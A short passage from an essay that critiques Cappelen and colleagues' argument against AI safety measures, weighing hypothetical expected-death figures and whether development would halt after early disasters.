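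People might also learn from failures, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer the first objection with a climbing analogy, in which chalk that is bad for one climb is bad for the next one too. They answer the second by arguing that the benefits are too speculative to justify the risk.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that people will keep developing more powerful AI until a catastrophe happens. If people in the example stopped after the third generation, safety measures would reduce expected deaths from 155,000 to 91,000. If they stopped after the fourth, the measures would slightly increase expected deaths, from 780,000 to 820,000. Whether safety measures help therefore depends on how soon people stop. This is a strong reason to combine safety research with the ability to halt development.

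The argument also depends on an early failure stopping AI from becoming more capable, or at least limiting how capable it becomes. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were short, but the incidents behind them killed nobody, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people might have a more lasting effect. If development resumed after each disaster, though, withholding safety measures would add early deaths without preventing the worst disasters.
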